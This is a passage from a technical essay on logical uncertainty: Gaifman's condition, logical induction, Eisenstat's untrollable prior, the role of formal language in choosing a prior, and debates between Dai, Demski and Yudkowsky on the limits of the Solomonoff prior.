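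The rule also ignores logic. PA refutes "every number is different from 10^100" in a line or two, but the rule gives it a probability that rises towards 1 until the search reaches 10^100. The rule can give equivalent sentences different probabilities. After a million even numbers have passed the test, it gives Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 1 − 1/1,000,000, but it gives an equivalent version that covers two even numbers in each case only 1 − 1/500,000.

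Demski's 2012 prior, which builds consistent theories from random sentences, respects logic but does not learn from cases in this way. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable in PA, and start the process from PA. With some positive probability q, the first sentence drawn is "some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes". This is consistent with PA, so the process keeps it. The conjecture's probability therefore never exceeds 1 − q, however many cases we check.

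The resulting theory proves that a counterexample exists, but it also proves of each particular even number that it is not a counterexample. Logicians call such theories omega-inconsistent. Another example is PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. Such theories can still be consistent, because first-order logic cannot rule out objects beyond the ordinary numbers.

### Gaifman's condition

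In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman introduced a condition on priors that rules this out. For every formula φ(x), as n grows,

P(for all x, φ(x)) = lim P(φ(0) and φ(1) and … and φ(n)).

To see what this changes, let p be the prior probability that the general statement is true, and q the probability that it is false although every instance is true. After the reasoner learns the first n instances, Bayes' rule gives the general statement the probability

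p / P(φ(0) and … and φ(n)).

The denominator falls towards p + q, so the reasoner's confidence tends to p/(p + q). If p is 0.3 and q is 0.1, the confidence never rises above 0.75. Gaifman's condition makes q equal to 0, so the confidence tends to 1 whenever p is positive.

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) use Gaifman's condition to get a prior that allows evidence to confirm general hypotheses. They work in higher-order logic, which can quantify over functions and properties as well as objects. Confirmation also requires p to be positive, so they require possible events to have positive probability, which is a form of a principle from the nineteenth-century philosopher Antoine Augustin Cournot. The strongest version of this principle, which gives positive probability to every sentence that is true in some interpretation, conflicts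 with Gaifman's condition.

An example from arithmetic shows the conflict. Robinson arithmetic has finitely many axioms, so one can join them and the claim that PA is inconsistent into a single sentence. This sentence is consistent, so the strong principle gives it positive probability. But it implies that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA, while Robinson arithmetic refutes this for each number separately, so Gaifman's condition gives the sentence probability 0. Hutter and colleagues settle for a weaker principle, which covers only interpretations where every false general statement has a counterexample that the language can name. They construct priors that satisfy both this principle and Gaifman's condition, and prove that a reasoner with such priors learns true general statements in the limit.

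In arithmetic, however, the condition is extremely demanding. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that if a prior satisfies it and is certain of PA's axioms, then it gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. The proof works up the arithmetical hierarchy:

- **Σ1:** PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, so these have probability 1. If a Σ1 sentence is false, PA refutes each instance, so the probability that one of the first n instances holds is always 0. By Gaifman's condition, the sentence has probability 0.
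- **Π1:** These are the negations of Σ1 sentences, so their probabilities are also correct.
- **Σ2:** A true Σ2 sentence has a true Π1 instance, which already has probability 1. A false one has only false instances, so its probability is 0 by the same argument as before. Higher levels work the same way.

By Tarski's theorem, no arithmetical formula defines such a prior, so no program can approximate it, even in the limit. The proof also works with Robinson arithmetic in place of PA. So if a prior obeys Gaifman's condition and gives any positive probability to the conjunction of Robinson arithmetic's axioms, conditioning it on that sentence yields all arithmetical truth. *Logical Induction* notes that the proposal of Hutter and colleagues has no computable approximation, and credits this result to Will Sawin and Demski.

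*Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) accepts this consequence. It treats arithmetic as fixed and uses probabilities for empirical claims, such as whether the thirteenth coin toss lands heads. It also proves that priors must be harder to define if they give positive probability to wider classes of consistent sentences. The framework suits a scientist who takes mathematics for granted, but it cannot represent uncertainty about arithmetic itself.

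### Beliefs that settle in the limit

The case-checking rule suggests a more modest standard. If we turn its probabilities into answers, the program outputs "yes" for Goldbach's conjecture and changes to "no" only if it finds a counterexample. It changes its answer at most once, although checking cases can never confirm that a "yes" is final. More generally, Godziszewski (2015) calls a set learnable if some procedure gives, for each input, a finite sequence of yeses and nos that ends with the correct answer.

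In 1965 E. Mark Gold and Putnam independently showed that a program can learn a class of questions in this sense exactly when the class is definable both by a Σ2 formula and by a Π2 formula, or equivalently, when a program with a halting oracle could decide it. A program can therefore learn the truth of Π1 sentences but not of Π2 sentences. For the twin prime conjecture, a program could answer "yes" each time it finds a new pair and then go back to "no" until it finds the next. The program eventually settles on "no" if the conjecture is false, but keeps changing its answer forever if the conjecture is true.

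The definition is only informative for infinite classes of questions. For any single sentence with a truth value, either the program that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no" is correct from the start. Dai's proposal has the same problem, and the remedy is to require one program for the whole class.

In *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, Godziszewski argues that we may equate what is mathematically knowable with what an algorithm can learn. He also proves that adding a minimal set of undecidable sentences to the axioms of arithmetic gives a theory that is not learnable, and uses this to explain why people find undecidable sentences so difficult. PA together with all true Π1 sentences is an example of an unlearnable theory, even though its additional axioms form a learnable class. The theory proves every true Σ2 sentence and no false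 one, so a program that learned its theorems would also learn which Σ2 sentences are true, which no program can do.

The proposal gives Dai a definite standard that goes beyond proof, but "knowable" seems too strong. Someone who says "yes" to Goldbach's conjecture may have reached the final, correct answer, but cannot rule out that a counterexample will turn up tomorrow.

Robert Jeroslow's experimental logics allow even more changes of mind. *Experimental logics and Π30 theories* describes them as models of human reasoning by trial and error, in which the reasoner may add or drop axioms. A computable rule determines which formulas the reasoner accepts at each time. For example, a reasoner could accept the twin prime conjecture whenever it finds a new pair of twin primes, then drop the conjecture a moment later. It would accept the conjecture infinitely often exactly when the conjecture is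 true. Recurring acceptance can therefore distinguish true Π2 statements from false ones, but the reasoner never settles on believing the true ones.

Beliefs that settle may settle on a falsehood, even if they obey logic. Mercier and colleagues use a construction that starts from PA and goes through all sentences in a fixed order, adding each one unless the theory so far refutes it, in which case it adds the negation. A program can approximate the resulting theory by accepting sentences provisionally and revising its choices as it finds refutations. Giving the theory's sentences probability 1 and all others probability 0 yields a coherent prior, and mixing several such priors gives intermediate probabilities. But if the first sentence on the list is "PA is inconsistent", the construction accepts this falsehood because PA cannot refute it.

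Mercier and colleagues do not consider such priors accessible to finite reasoners. At any stage, the program's estimate may be far from the limit, and we cannot tell whether it is too high or too low. There is also no guarantee about how quickly the estimate improves. Statisticians usually know something about this when they rely on results that hold only in the limit.

### The cost of certainty about Π1 sentences

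Demski had hoped to combine case-checking with the laws of probability. The reasoner would become certain of true Π1 sentences, but would keep its probabilities for harder questions it could not settle away from 0 and 1. The consistency of a deduction system is a Π1 sentence, so the reasoner would also eventually become confident that PA, ZFC and any other consistent system is consistent, although none of these systems can prove its own consistency.

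At a workshop in July 2013, Sawin, a mathematician then at Princeton, proved that the hope fails. He and Demski wrote up the result, which MIRI's *New report*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises. One can state the assumptions as follows:

1. For each sentence A, a program computes estimates P₁(A), P₂(A), P₃(A) and so on, which converge to a limit P(A).
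2. The limits obey the laws of probability, with the theorems of PA at probability 1.
3. P(A) = 1 for every true Π1 sentence A.

Under these assumptions, some short, true Π2 sentences have limiting probabilities as low as one likes. To see why, choose a small number ε, such as one in a million. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to

for every N there is an n > N such that Pₙ(⌜D⌝) < ε.

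D has Π2 form. Suppose it is false. Then, from some particular N onwards, every estimate for D is at least ε. This is a true Π1 sentence, so its limiting probability is 1. It implies not-D, so P(not D) = 1 and P(D) = 0. But estimates that stay at or above ε cannot converge to 0, so D must be true. Its estimates therefore fall below ε infinitely often, and P(D) is at most ε.

The result is even worse if D instead states that its estimates fall below every positive bound 1/k infinitely often. By the same argument, D is then true and P(D) is exactly 0, so conditioning on further evidence cannot raise P(D).

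Demski considered this a severe failure, because the purpose of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements is to avoid being completely wrong when we don't know whether they are true. The theorem rules out a general method with all three properties. But D is artificial, and the theorem does not imply that natural Π2 sentences like the twin prime conjecture must have low probabilities.

Each approach so far lacks at least one of the desired properties. No program can approximate a prior that satisfies Gaifman's condition and is certain of PA, and Demski's 2012 prior does not become certain of all true Π1 sentences. Another workshop suggestion was to build theories from random Π1 sentences only. The reasoner can then become certain of the true ones, but its theory may never prove or disprove a more complex sentence A, so the probabilities of A and not-A can add up to less than 1.

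### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* also drops the requirement that a reasoner be certain of all true Π1 sentences. It studies how the reasoner's probabilities should behave before proofs arrive. The reasoner starts with a formal language and a deductive process, a program that gradually lists the theorems of a chosen theory, such as PA. Each day, the reasoner sets prices between $0 and $1 for sentences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so its price serves as the sentence's probability.

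A trader is a polynomial-time program that buys and sells shares, with trades that vary continuously with the prices. We value its holdings under every assignment of truth values that the theorems listed so far do not rule out by propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed bound while its possible gains grow without limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits it.

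The criterion has several consequences for prices:

- **They converge.** Suppose the price of the twin prime conjecture fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could keep buying one share at the low price and selling it at the high price. It would gain at least 20 cents each time and never have more than 40 cents at risk.
- **They are coherent in the limit.** Suppose A implies B, but A cost at least 10 cents more than B infinitely often. Once the implication was on the list, a trader could keep selling a share of A and buying one of B. It would gain 10 cents each time, and B would pay at least as much as A.
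- **They do not become extreme without proof.** Suppose the price of a sentence tended to 0 although the theory never refuted it. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8 and so on. It would spend less than $1 in total, but its possible winnings would grow without limit. A similar strategy prevents the price of an unprovable sentence from tending to $1.

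The last strategy works because possible gains count even if nobody ever settles the bet. So when a theory neither proves nor refutes a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between $0 and $1. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but PA cannot prove it, its limiting price is below $1, even though the deductive process eventually confirms every case. The same applies to Con(PA). But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the day-n price of the bounded version, "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols", tends to $1.

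Logical induction also handles the π example that was a problem for priors that draw programs at random. If no efficient trader can predict late digits of π better than chance, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. The limiting prices strictly dominate the Solomonoff prior on bit sequences about which the axioms imply nothing.

A program can set prices that meet the criterion. It lists all the traders, gives them limited budgets and combines them into one large trader. Each day, it searches for prices at which this combined trader can make only a negligible profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because trades vary continuously with prices. But the method is far from practical. According to the paper, the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, the known bounds on its rate of convergence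 are poor, and it does not choose which questions to work on.

Logical induction takes a language and a theory as given, so it does not help with choosing an adequate language or a sound theory. It assigns no price to a statement the language cannot express. Suppose the deductive process lists the theorems of PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The price of that axiom tends to $1, and the market still meets the logical induction criterion. No trader can profit from the axiom's falsehood, because truth assignments that make it false no longer count once it is on the list.

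### Theorems in a misleading order

The probabilities a logical inductor assigns converge in whatever order the theorems arrive, but the inductor does not revise them by Bayes' rule. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that if a reasoner instead conditions a computable prior on each new theorem, someone who chooses which proofs to present can push its beliefs up and down without presenting a false statement. The paper includes a version of this result due mainly to Scott Garrabrant.

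Suppose a program computes exact probabilities that obey propositional logic, with a positive probability for every theorem of PA. Let A be a sentence whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1. Then PA has a theorem T for which P(T given A) is at most 1/2. If it had no such theorem, the probability given A would be above 1/2 for every theorem and below 1/2 for every sentence that PA refutes. A program could then use these probabilities to accept all theorems and reject all refutable sentences, which the first section showed is impossible.

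When the reasoner then sees a proof of "A implies T", which is a theorem because T is, it rules out the cases where A is true and T is false. This removes at least half of A's probability and none of not-A's, so the odds of A fall by at least half. If A started at 1/2, it is now at most 1/3, and further theorems of this kind reduce it to at most 1/5, then 1/9 and so on. Theorems of the form "not-A implies T" have the opposite effect. As long as A's probability stays strictly between 0 and 1, one can drive it up and down forever.

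The post compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox, the theorem that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the same size. The proof uses the axiom of choice, a standard axiom of set theory, and some people trust the axiom less after learning this. Their reaction may be reasonable on its own, but someone who sees only the strange consequences of an axiom, and none of the strange consequences of rejecting it, gets a one-sided picture. Reasoners can mislead themselves in this way even without an adversary, through their choice of which theorems to prove next. A bad order of proofs can also mislead them about decidable sentences, making them very confident in a sentence shortly before someone refutes it.

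One diagnosis is that the reasoner ignores how it came to see a particular theorem. If someone hands us only red balls from a pit, what we should conclude about the pit depends on whether they picked the balls at random. *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) describes how Sam Eisenstat used this idea to construct a prior that avoids the problem. The prior works like Demski's 2012 prior, but checks for contradictions using only propositional logic. The reasoner treats the resulting sequence of sentences as the order in which it will learn facts. When someone proves B, the reasoner updates on "B came next", not just on "B is true".

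In the four-sentence example from the section on building a prior, updating on B being true gave A a probability of 9/19, whereas updating on B having come first gives 4/7.

Let μ(A) be the probability that the generator produces A on a given draw. While the sentences learned so far do not decide A, the next draw could be A with probability μ(A), so the reasoner's probability for A is at least μ(A). For the same reason, it is at most 1 − μ(not A). In the example, μ(A) is 1/2 and μ(not A) is 1/4, so the reasoner's probability for A must stay between 0.5 and 0.75 until it learns facts that decide A. The value 9/19 is below this range, and 4/7 is within it.

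Eisenstat's prior has two other advantages. A program can compute its probabilities to any desired accuracy, because checking propositional consistency always finishes. And as the reasoner learns more, its probabilities converge to limits that depend only on which sentences it eventually learns, not on the order in which it learns them. If it eventually learns every theorem of PA, the limits are fully coherent and give all those theorems probability 1. But if PA cannot prove Goldbach's conjecture, the bounds also prevent the reasoner from becoming certain of it by checking cases.

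Like other methods that draw one sentence at a time, the prior also has no direct way to come to trust an infinite list of sentences as a whole. Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, proposes adding randomly chosen programs that inspect the sequence so far and veto some continuations within a time limit. A program that has never vetoed a true theorem gains influence over what the reasoner expects next. The proposal is only a sketch, and one unsolved problem is that a useful program may eventually veto both a sentence and its negation. Appel also objects that full propositional consistency is too demanding, because it leaves no room for uncertainty about huge formulas built from "and", "or" and "not", even though checking them can take impractically long.

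In 2026, Mercier and colleagues still regarded it as an open problem to find a computable prior over arithmetic that learns logically. They suggested allowing inconsistent possibilities and requiring only that a reasoner who has learned A and "A implies B" be certain of B. Eisenstat's prior already meets this requirement by treating a sentence such as "for all n, A(n)" as a single unit, with no connection to A(5) until the reasoner learns that the first implies the second.

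## Why the choice of language comes first for a prior

Logical induction, Eisenstat's prior and the other methods of assigning probabilities to unproved statements all start from a fixed formal language and give no probability to anything that language cannot express. Demski discussed the choice of language in the second half of his 2009 reply to Dai, where he wrote that the question of which mathematical statements are meaningful is more basic than the question of which truths are knowable.

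### One definition, two languages

Demski did not explain how the first half of his reply leads to the second. If Dai's L is read as the pooled theorems of all sound computable systems, it is the set of true sentences in whatever language those systems use. Defining L therefore requires choosing a language first, and different languages give different sets.

Let A₀ be the language of arithmetic, and let A₁ be A₀ plus a symbol T that applies to the code numbers of exactly the true sentences of A₀. Dai's definition gives all the truths of arithmetic when applied to A₀. It gives many more when applied to A₁, such as "every theorem of PA is true". No single sentence of A₀ expresses this, although A₀ can express some of its consequences, such as the consistency of PA. One can go on to A₂, which adds a truth predicate for A₁, and so on. The definition works equally well at every stage, so it gives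 no reason to prefer one language to another.

Choosing a universal machine for the Solomonoff prior is a milder problem than choosing a language, because any two universal machines can simulate each other. A₀ can be translated into A₁, but A₁ can't be translated into A₀, because by Tarski's theorem no formula of A₀ can define T.

Dai asked what can be proved, and Demski answered with a question about what can be stated, so one could object that he changed the subject. Demski called the collapse only "an indication" that the widest set of knowable truths is not the real problem. His step follows if L is defined by pooling all sound systems, because that definition requires choosing a language first, and the language then determines L. It does not follow if L is restricted to truths that a mind has grounds to accept. How far such knowledge extends is then a separate question, which Demski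 agreed was still interesting. But even this smaller L is a set of sentences, so it also requires a language.

The change of subject is appropriate for a prior because a prior has to give probabilities to both true and false sentences, and L contains only the true ones.

### The aliens' box

Some years before the exchange with Demski, Dai (2005) described in *is induction unformalizable?* what can go wrong when a prior depends on a limited language. In his example, aliens offer to sell us black boxes that work as halting oracles, answering one query an hour. They provide a free sample, and our best scientists find nothing wrong with it. But the artificial intelligence that protects the Earth from interstellar fraud uses the Solomonoff prior, which gives zero probability to the existence of halting oracles. It concludes that the sample was right by chance and forbids the sale.

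The Solomonoff prior gives the full sequence of a halting oracle's answers probability zero because it distributes its weight over programs, and no program prints that whole sequence. Some programs describe random processes, such as flipping a fair coin, which could produce any finite run of the answers. But the probability that a fair coin produces one particular infinite sequence is zero.

A prior based on more powerful machines has the same problem. If its programs can consult a halting oracle, it gives the aliens' box positive probability but gives zero probability to a box that solves the halting problem for those programs. Dai had earlier proposed using descriptions in the language of set theory instead. A description of l symbols, in an alphabet of n symbols, would add n^−l to the weight of the object it describes. This covers halting oracles of every level, but the aliens could then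 offer a box that decides the truth of every statement of set theory. By Tarski's theorem, no formula in the language of set theory defines the box's answers, so the box gets no weight.

Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012) makes the same argument about a prior based on second-order logic. More generally, a prior that weights objects by their definitions in a language L gives zero probability to a box that decides truth in L. Dai thought that people would give such a box a small but positive probability. In the comments, he asked for a method of induction that does this for any formal language, or else a principled explanation of why the probability should be zero. Yudkowsky replied that the phrase "for any formal language" is a problem, because no language in the set it covers contains the truth predicate for all of them together. He therefore doubted that the fault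 lay with induction.

### What zero probability costs

Nobody observes an infinite sequence. One commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* pointed out that the Solomonoff prior gives every finite sequence a positive probability, so its user never runs into a contradiction. How well this answers Dai depends on how small those probabilities become.

A short ordinary program can imitate a halting box, which reports whether any given program stops, on a large number of questions. Suppose the scientists ask about every program of up to 20 bits, about two million in all, in a fixed order. An impostor that contains the slowest of the programs that stop can run it to the end, count its steps, and run each of the others for the same number of steps. Any program that has not stopped by then never will. The impostor therefore answers all two million questions correctly, and it needs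 only about 20 bits for the slowest program plus a fixed number for its instructions. By dominance, the Solomonoff predictor's total log loss on the answers is at most the impostor's length in bits. If the instructions take 500 bits, the predictor gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 or less at most 520 times. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of questions that such an impostor can answer.

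The prior gives zero probability to the hypothesis that the box will be right forever, but the verdict in Dai's story does not follow from that. The prior gives far more weight to impostors than to pure chance, and it predicts correct answers to almost all of the two million questions, which would take more than 200 years to ask at one an hour. Someone who wants reliable answers for the next century could still buy the box.

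Another commenter added that trusting the box is itself a computable strategy. A predictor can ask the box which programs will stop and rely on its answers, with some other method as a fallback. The Solomonoff mixture already contains this strategy. Dai's human thinks "uncomputable thoughts" with the help of such a device. For the same reason, a predictor that also sees the device's answers can do about as well as the human.

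In *RE: is induction unformalizable?*, Goertzel (2005) made the stronger claim that a finite mind cannot distinguish "uncomputable" from "uncomputable within my resources", and should therefore give the two the same probability. But they lead to different predictions. A box that only imitates a halting oracle will eventually give a wrong answer if it is asked about longer and longer programs, whereas a true oracle never will. A finite record of answers cannot prove that the box is a true oracle, but finite evidence cannot prove a general law of nature either.

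Checking the box is also harder than Dai's story suggests. Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) considers a light in the sky that flashes the answers to halting questions, and argues that people who could not already solve these problems would not know from the light that its answers were true. If the answer is that a program never halts, one can only wait to see whether it is refuted, as with Goldbach's conjecture.

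For other data, the zero leads to much larger losses. Chaitin's constant, Ω, is the probability that a universal machine halts on a program generated by coin tosses. A machine with a halting oracle can compute the binary digits of Ω, but no ordinary program can compress them by more than a fixed number of bits. If the aliens' box prints these digits, the Solomonoff predictor does essentially no better than guessing, so its total loss grows without limit, by about one bit per digit. A prior over descriptions in the language of arithmetic includes the definition of Ω, so its total loss stays below a fixed bound. The choice of language can therefore make an unlimited difference to predictions about finite data. However, no program can approximate this richer prior, even in the limit.

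Gaifman and Snir use the concept of a random sequence as an example of what a language adds to probability theory. The digits of Ω are random for a reasoner whose hypotheses are programs but completely determined for one whose hypotheses are arithmetical definitions.

### Describing the box without defining it

In a 2010 discussion with Dai, Vladimir Nesov proposed a prior that gives weight to sentences rather than individual objects, with each sentence's weight depending on the length of its shortest equivalent. A sentence stands for the class of all structures in which it is true, so sentences can describe any structure at least partly, even if no sentence singles it out. Gaifman and Snir use a formal version of this idea, in which each sentence corresponds to the set of possible worlds where it holds.

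This is a better answer to the truth box than it may seem. Add to the language of arithmetic a symbol B, with no fixed interpretation, for "the box answers yes". Four conditions then describe a box that is right about arithmetic:

- It answers yes to an equation exactly when the two sides are equal.
- It answers yes to "not S" exactly when it does not answer yes to S.
- It answers yes to "S and R" exactly when it answers yes to both S and R.
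- It answers yes to "for all n, S(n)" exactly when it answers yes to S(0), S(1), S(2) and so on.

For the ordinary numbers, only a box that is right about every sentence of arithmetic meets all four conditions. Tarski's theorem shows that arithmetic alone cannot define the box's answers, but it does not rule out describing them in a language that has a name for the box. One can write the conditions as a single consistent sentence, and Demski's 2012 prior gives every consistent sentence a positive probability. Dai's argument therefore works against priors that weight objects by their definitions, but not against every prior over sentences.

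Nesov accepted a drawback of his approach, which is that in first-order logic the sentence also describes structures other than the intended one. The symbol B also had to be added to the language. If the aliens offer a box that decides truth in this enlarged language, describing it requires another symbol. A language can have an unlimited supply of spare symbols, but because of the liar paradox, no sentence in it can consistently describe a box that is right about every sentence in the language, including those about the box itself.

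Nesov also argued that a language needs to cover only what a person's preferences refer to. Dai asked why any known logical language should be rich enough for that. Nesov thought existing languages would do for a first attempt and that one could extend them later. Under his criterion, the language still comes first, but the choice depends on what someone values. For example, a buyer who wants correct answers for a century needs only a language for finite records, while a mathematician who cares whether the box is right about all of arithmetic needs a language that can express this.

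### Berry's argument

Dai's argument from Berry's paradox applies to any prior P over the whole numbers, without needing a box. Let x be the smallest number for which P(x) is less than 1/3^^^3, where 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3^3^3…, about 7.6 trillion 3s high. This description of x is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give x much more than 1/3^^^3. By definition P gives x less, so P is not the prior we wanted. For a smaller example, if P(n) is 2^−(n+1) and the threshold is one in a million, x is 19.

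Commenters on Dai's 2012 post objected that the description of x mentions P, so it is short only if P has a short description. They added that for the Solomonoff prior the description is not a program. We can approximate the prior's values from below, but this never confirms that a value is below a threshold, so we cannot compute x. Dai agreed that the Solomonoff prior does not count the description. He thought a correct version of Occam's razor should count it, because we cannot rule out a physical device that could find x and present it to us. The argument rests on the same intuition as the aliens' box, that a brief and meaningful description deserves some weight even if no program corresponds to it. Someone who rejects that intuition for the box has no reason to accept it here.

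In the 2009 thread, Demski asked whether the paradox follows just from requiring that a prior dominate other priors. Dai answered with a version that makes no assumption about short descriptions. For each n, let xₙ be the first object for which P(xₙ) is less than 1/3^^^n. A new prior P′ gives xₙ the probability 1/3ⁿ and reduces all the other probabilities in P by a common factor, so that the total is 1. For n = 2, P gives x₂ a probability of less than one in 7,625,597,484,987, while P′ gives it one in nine, which is more than 800 billion times as much. The ratio grows without limit as n increases, so P does not dominate P′.

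Dai stated the result for Tarski's hierarchy, the series of languages that begins with A₀, A₁ and A₂. If P is definable at one level, P′ is definable at most one level higher. For arithmetic, the same level is enough, because an arithmetical formula that defines P can be turned into one that defines P′. So no arithmetically definable prior dominates all the others. With a truth predicate for arithmetic, one can define a weighted mixture that dominates them all. But by the same argument, this mixture does not dominate every prior definable in its own language.

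*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* proves related results for priors over bit sequences:

| What a program can do with the priors | Does one of them dominate all the others? |
|---|---|
| Compute them to any accuracy | No |
| Approximate them from below | Yes, the Solomonoff prior does |
| Approximate them in the limit, with no known error | No |

The middle row is an exception because constructing P′ requires finding objects whose probability is below a threshold, which can't be done by approximating probabilities from below. The class also includes priors whose probabilities add up to less than 1, since a program may stop printing.

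### Putnam against Carnap

Putnam's 1963 argument has a similar structure. Carnap wanted a formula for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. As Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam thought that such a formula should meet two conditions:

- If the data follow a computable pattern, the probability that the next case will fit the pattern eventually rises above 1/2 and stays there.
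- One can compute how many more confirming cases it would take to raise that probability above 1/2.

No formula meets both conditions, because one can build a computable pattern that repeatedly goes against what the formula favours.

Putnam uses the formula to choose each next bit, and Dai uses the prior to find an object that it makes too unlikely. Each method produces something in the class the prior was supposed to cover. A prior outside the class can cover the class. Solomonoff met Putnam's first condition this way, but he had to give up the second. Weakening the second condition does not remove the problem. Sterkenburg shows that one can repeat Putnam's construction with a halting oracle, and that similar diagonal arguments apply at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

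The dispute with Carnap was also about language. Putnam's example of a pattern was a law that the prime-numbered positions, and only those, are red. Sterkenburg's *Universal Prediction* (2018) describes one of Carnap's early rules, which ignores the order of the observations. If r of the first t cases were red, the rule gives the next one a probability of (r + 1)/(t + 2) of being red. Under Putnam's law, 25 of the first 100 positions are red, so the rule gives position 101 a probability of only 26/102, or about 0.25, although 101 is prime. The probabilities also depend on the number of colour words in the language. Before any observations, the rule gives red a probability of 1/2 if there are two colour words, and the corresponding rule for three gives it 1/3.

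Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider the law about primes. He also wrote that his methods were only for simple observation languages, and that a theoretical language would need a new inductive logic. In saying this he concedes Demski's point, because the choice of a prior then depends on an earlier choice of language.

Putnam preferred a method that always accepts the first proposed hypothesis that the data have not refuted. This method will eventually accept any true computable hypothesis that someone proposes. Sterkenburg objects that it is no better off than Carnap's method, because its success depends on which hypotheses people propose. Any computable procedure for proposing them leaves some out, just as any computable prior fails on some patterns.

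### Bets against the Solomonoff predictor

Yudkowsky defends the Solomonoff prior despite these limits, because he argues that it only has to keep its log loss within a fixed amount of any computable reasoner's. Dai tried to find computable reasoners that do better than the prior anyway.

In his first example, the environment always does the opposite of what the predictor guesses, so the predictor is wrong every time. The computable rival always guesses 0. The predictor must guess 1 infinitely often, because if it guessed only 0 from some point on, the data after that would be all 1s and it would learn to guess 1. Whenever it guesses 1, the outcome is 0 and the rival is right, so the rival's lead in correct guesses grows without limit.

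The example fails if predictions are scored by log loss. A rival that is certain of 0 has an infinite loss the first time a 1 appears. A better rival gives each bit a probability of 1/2 and loses one bit per round. If this fair-coin hypothesis has a weight of 2^−10 in the mixture, the Solomonoff predictor loses at most 10 bits more than the coin over the infinite sequence. When the predictor gives the actual bit a probability of 1/2 − e, it loses at least 2.88e bits more than the coin on that round, so the values of e sum to less than 3.5. As Yudkowsky expected, the predictor always favors the wrong bit, but its bias shrinks toward zero.

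Someone who used the predictor to choose sides in even-money bets of a fixed size would still lose every bet. Yudkowsky blamed the opponent, comparing the game to choosing between two doors when someone who can predict the choice always puts a tiger behind the chosen door. Any fixed rule for choosing fails in that situation, whatever beliefs it is based on.

Dai's next example has no opponent. BB(n) is the largest number of 1s that a machine with n states can print on a blank tape before stopping. The data consist of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, and so on, doubling the number of states each time. BB(1), BB(2) and BB(4) are 1, 4 and 13, but BB(8) is too large to write out in ordinary digits. In each round, a player can bet on 0, which pays 1 if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise, or on 1, which always pays 2^−100.

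A human who knows where the data come from can prove that, after the first few rounds, always betting on 1 is better than always betting on 0. Betting on 0 until the next zero earns only 1, while betting on 1 during that time earns 2^−100 for each of an enormous number of rounds. The proof needs only a lower bound on BB, not its exact values.

A player who follows the Solomonoff prior bets on 0 whenever the prior assigns it a probability above 2^−100. This happens in rounds with a short description, for example when the current run of ones is twice as long as the previous one. The later zeros never fall in such rounds, because specifying the next busy beaver number takes far more than 100 bits, even given the earlier ones. The player therefore gives up 2^−100 at least once in every run of ones and gains nothing. These losses grow without bound, but extremely slowly.

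The example works as a betting problem, but under log loss the Solomonoff predictor easily wins. A program that contains the right 8-state machine can print the whole run of BB(8) ones, and describing that machine takes about 83 bits. The predictor's total loss on the run and the zero after it is therefore at most 83 bits plus a fixed overhead. A forecaster that always bets on 1 because it always gives 0 a probability below 2^−100 does far worse. If this probability stays constant, the tiny losses in each round add up to an astronomical total over BB(8) rounds. If the probability shrinks fast enough to avoid this, the loss when the zero arrives is astronomical instead. In Dai's game, a player can ignore the zeros because foreseeing one never earns more than 1.

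Dai anticipated the objection that the predictor's mistakes become too rare to matter. He proposed replacing the busy beaver numbers with a slowly growing sequence, in which each number is the smallest that takes more than 100 bits to describe given the earlier ones. The predictor then keeps making mistakes at a steady rate. But this sequence is defined by choosing numbers to which the prior assigns low probability, so it is close to being another sequence built to make the predictor fail.

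### Probabilities that nobody can compute

Dai's remaining example is the reasoner who gives 0 a probability of 1/BB(100). Suppose a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101). The expected payoff is BB(101)/BB(100), which is greater than 1 because BB always increases. The reasoner can therefore prefer this bet to a certain payment of 1 without knowing either number. Demski suggested treating such beliefs as an incompletely specified probability distribution, since the reasoner can prove only some facts about it, but he found it hard to see how such beliefs would lead to action in general.

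Yudkowsky's bound still applies to a single belief of this kind. BB(100) is a particular whole number, and a program that contains the right 100-state machine can compute it, although nobody knows which machine that is. Describing such a machine takes about 1,700 bits. The mixture therefore includes forecasts based on 1/BB(100), and the Solomonoff predictor's extra loss relative to them is at most about 1,700 bits plus a fixed overhead.

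Of Dai's examples, only the busy beaver game, which involves an infinite series of such beliefs, still counts against the Solomonoff predictor when forecasts are scored by log loss. In that game, the human can state for every i that the probability of a 1 in round i is the i-th bit of the sequence. If the scorer accepts this as a forecast, its log loss is zero, while the Solomonoff predictor's loss on the same data grows without limit because no program prints the sequence.

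It holds only if forecasters may use names for numbers that nobody can compute. Yudkowsky asked Dai to make clear the "admissible language of the problem and its solution", and some restriction is necessary. Without one, a forecaster could always state that the probability of a 1 is the value of the next bit, and get a perfect score on any data without knowing anything. This is like the system that has a truth as its only axiom. If forecasters could use only names from a fixed mathematical language, the predictor's rivals would include a perfect forecaster for every sequence definable in that language. By the diagonal argument, no prior definable in the same language can match all of them.

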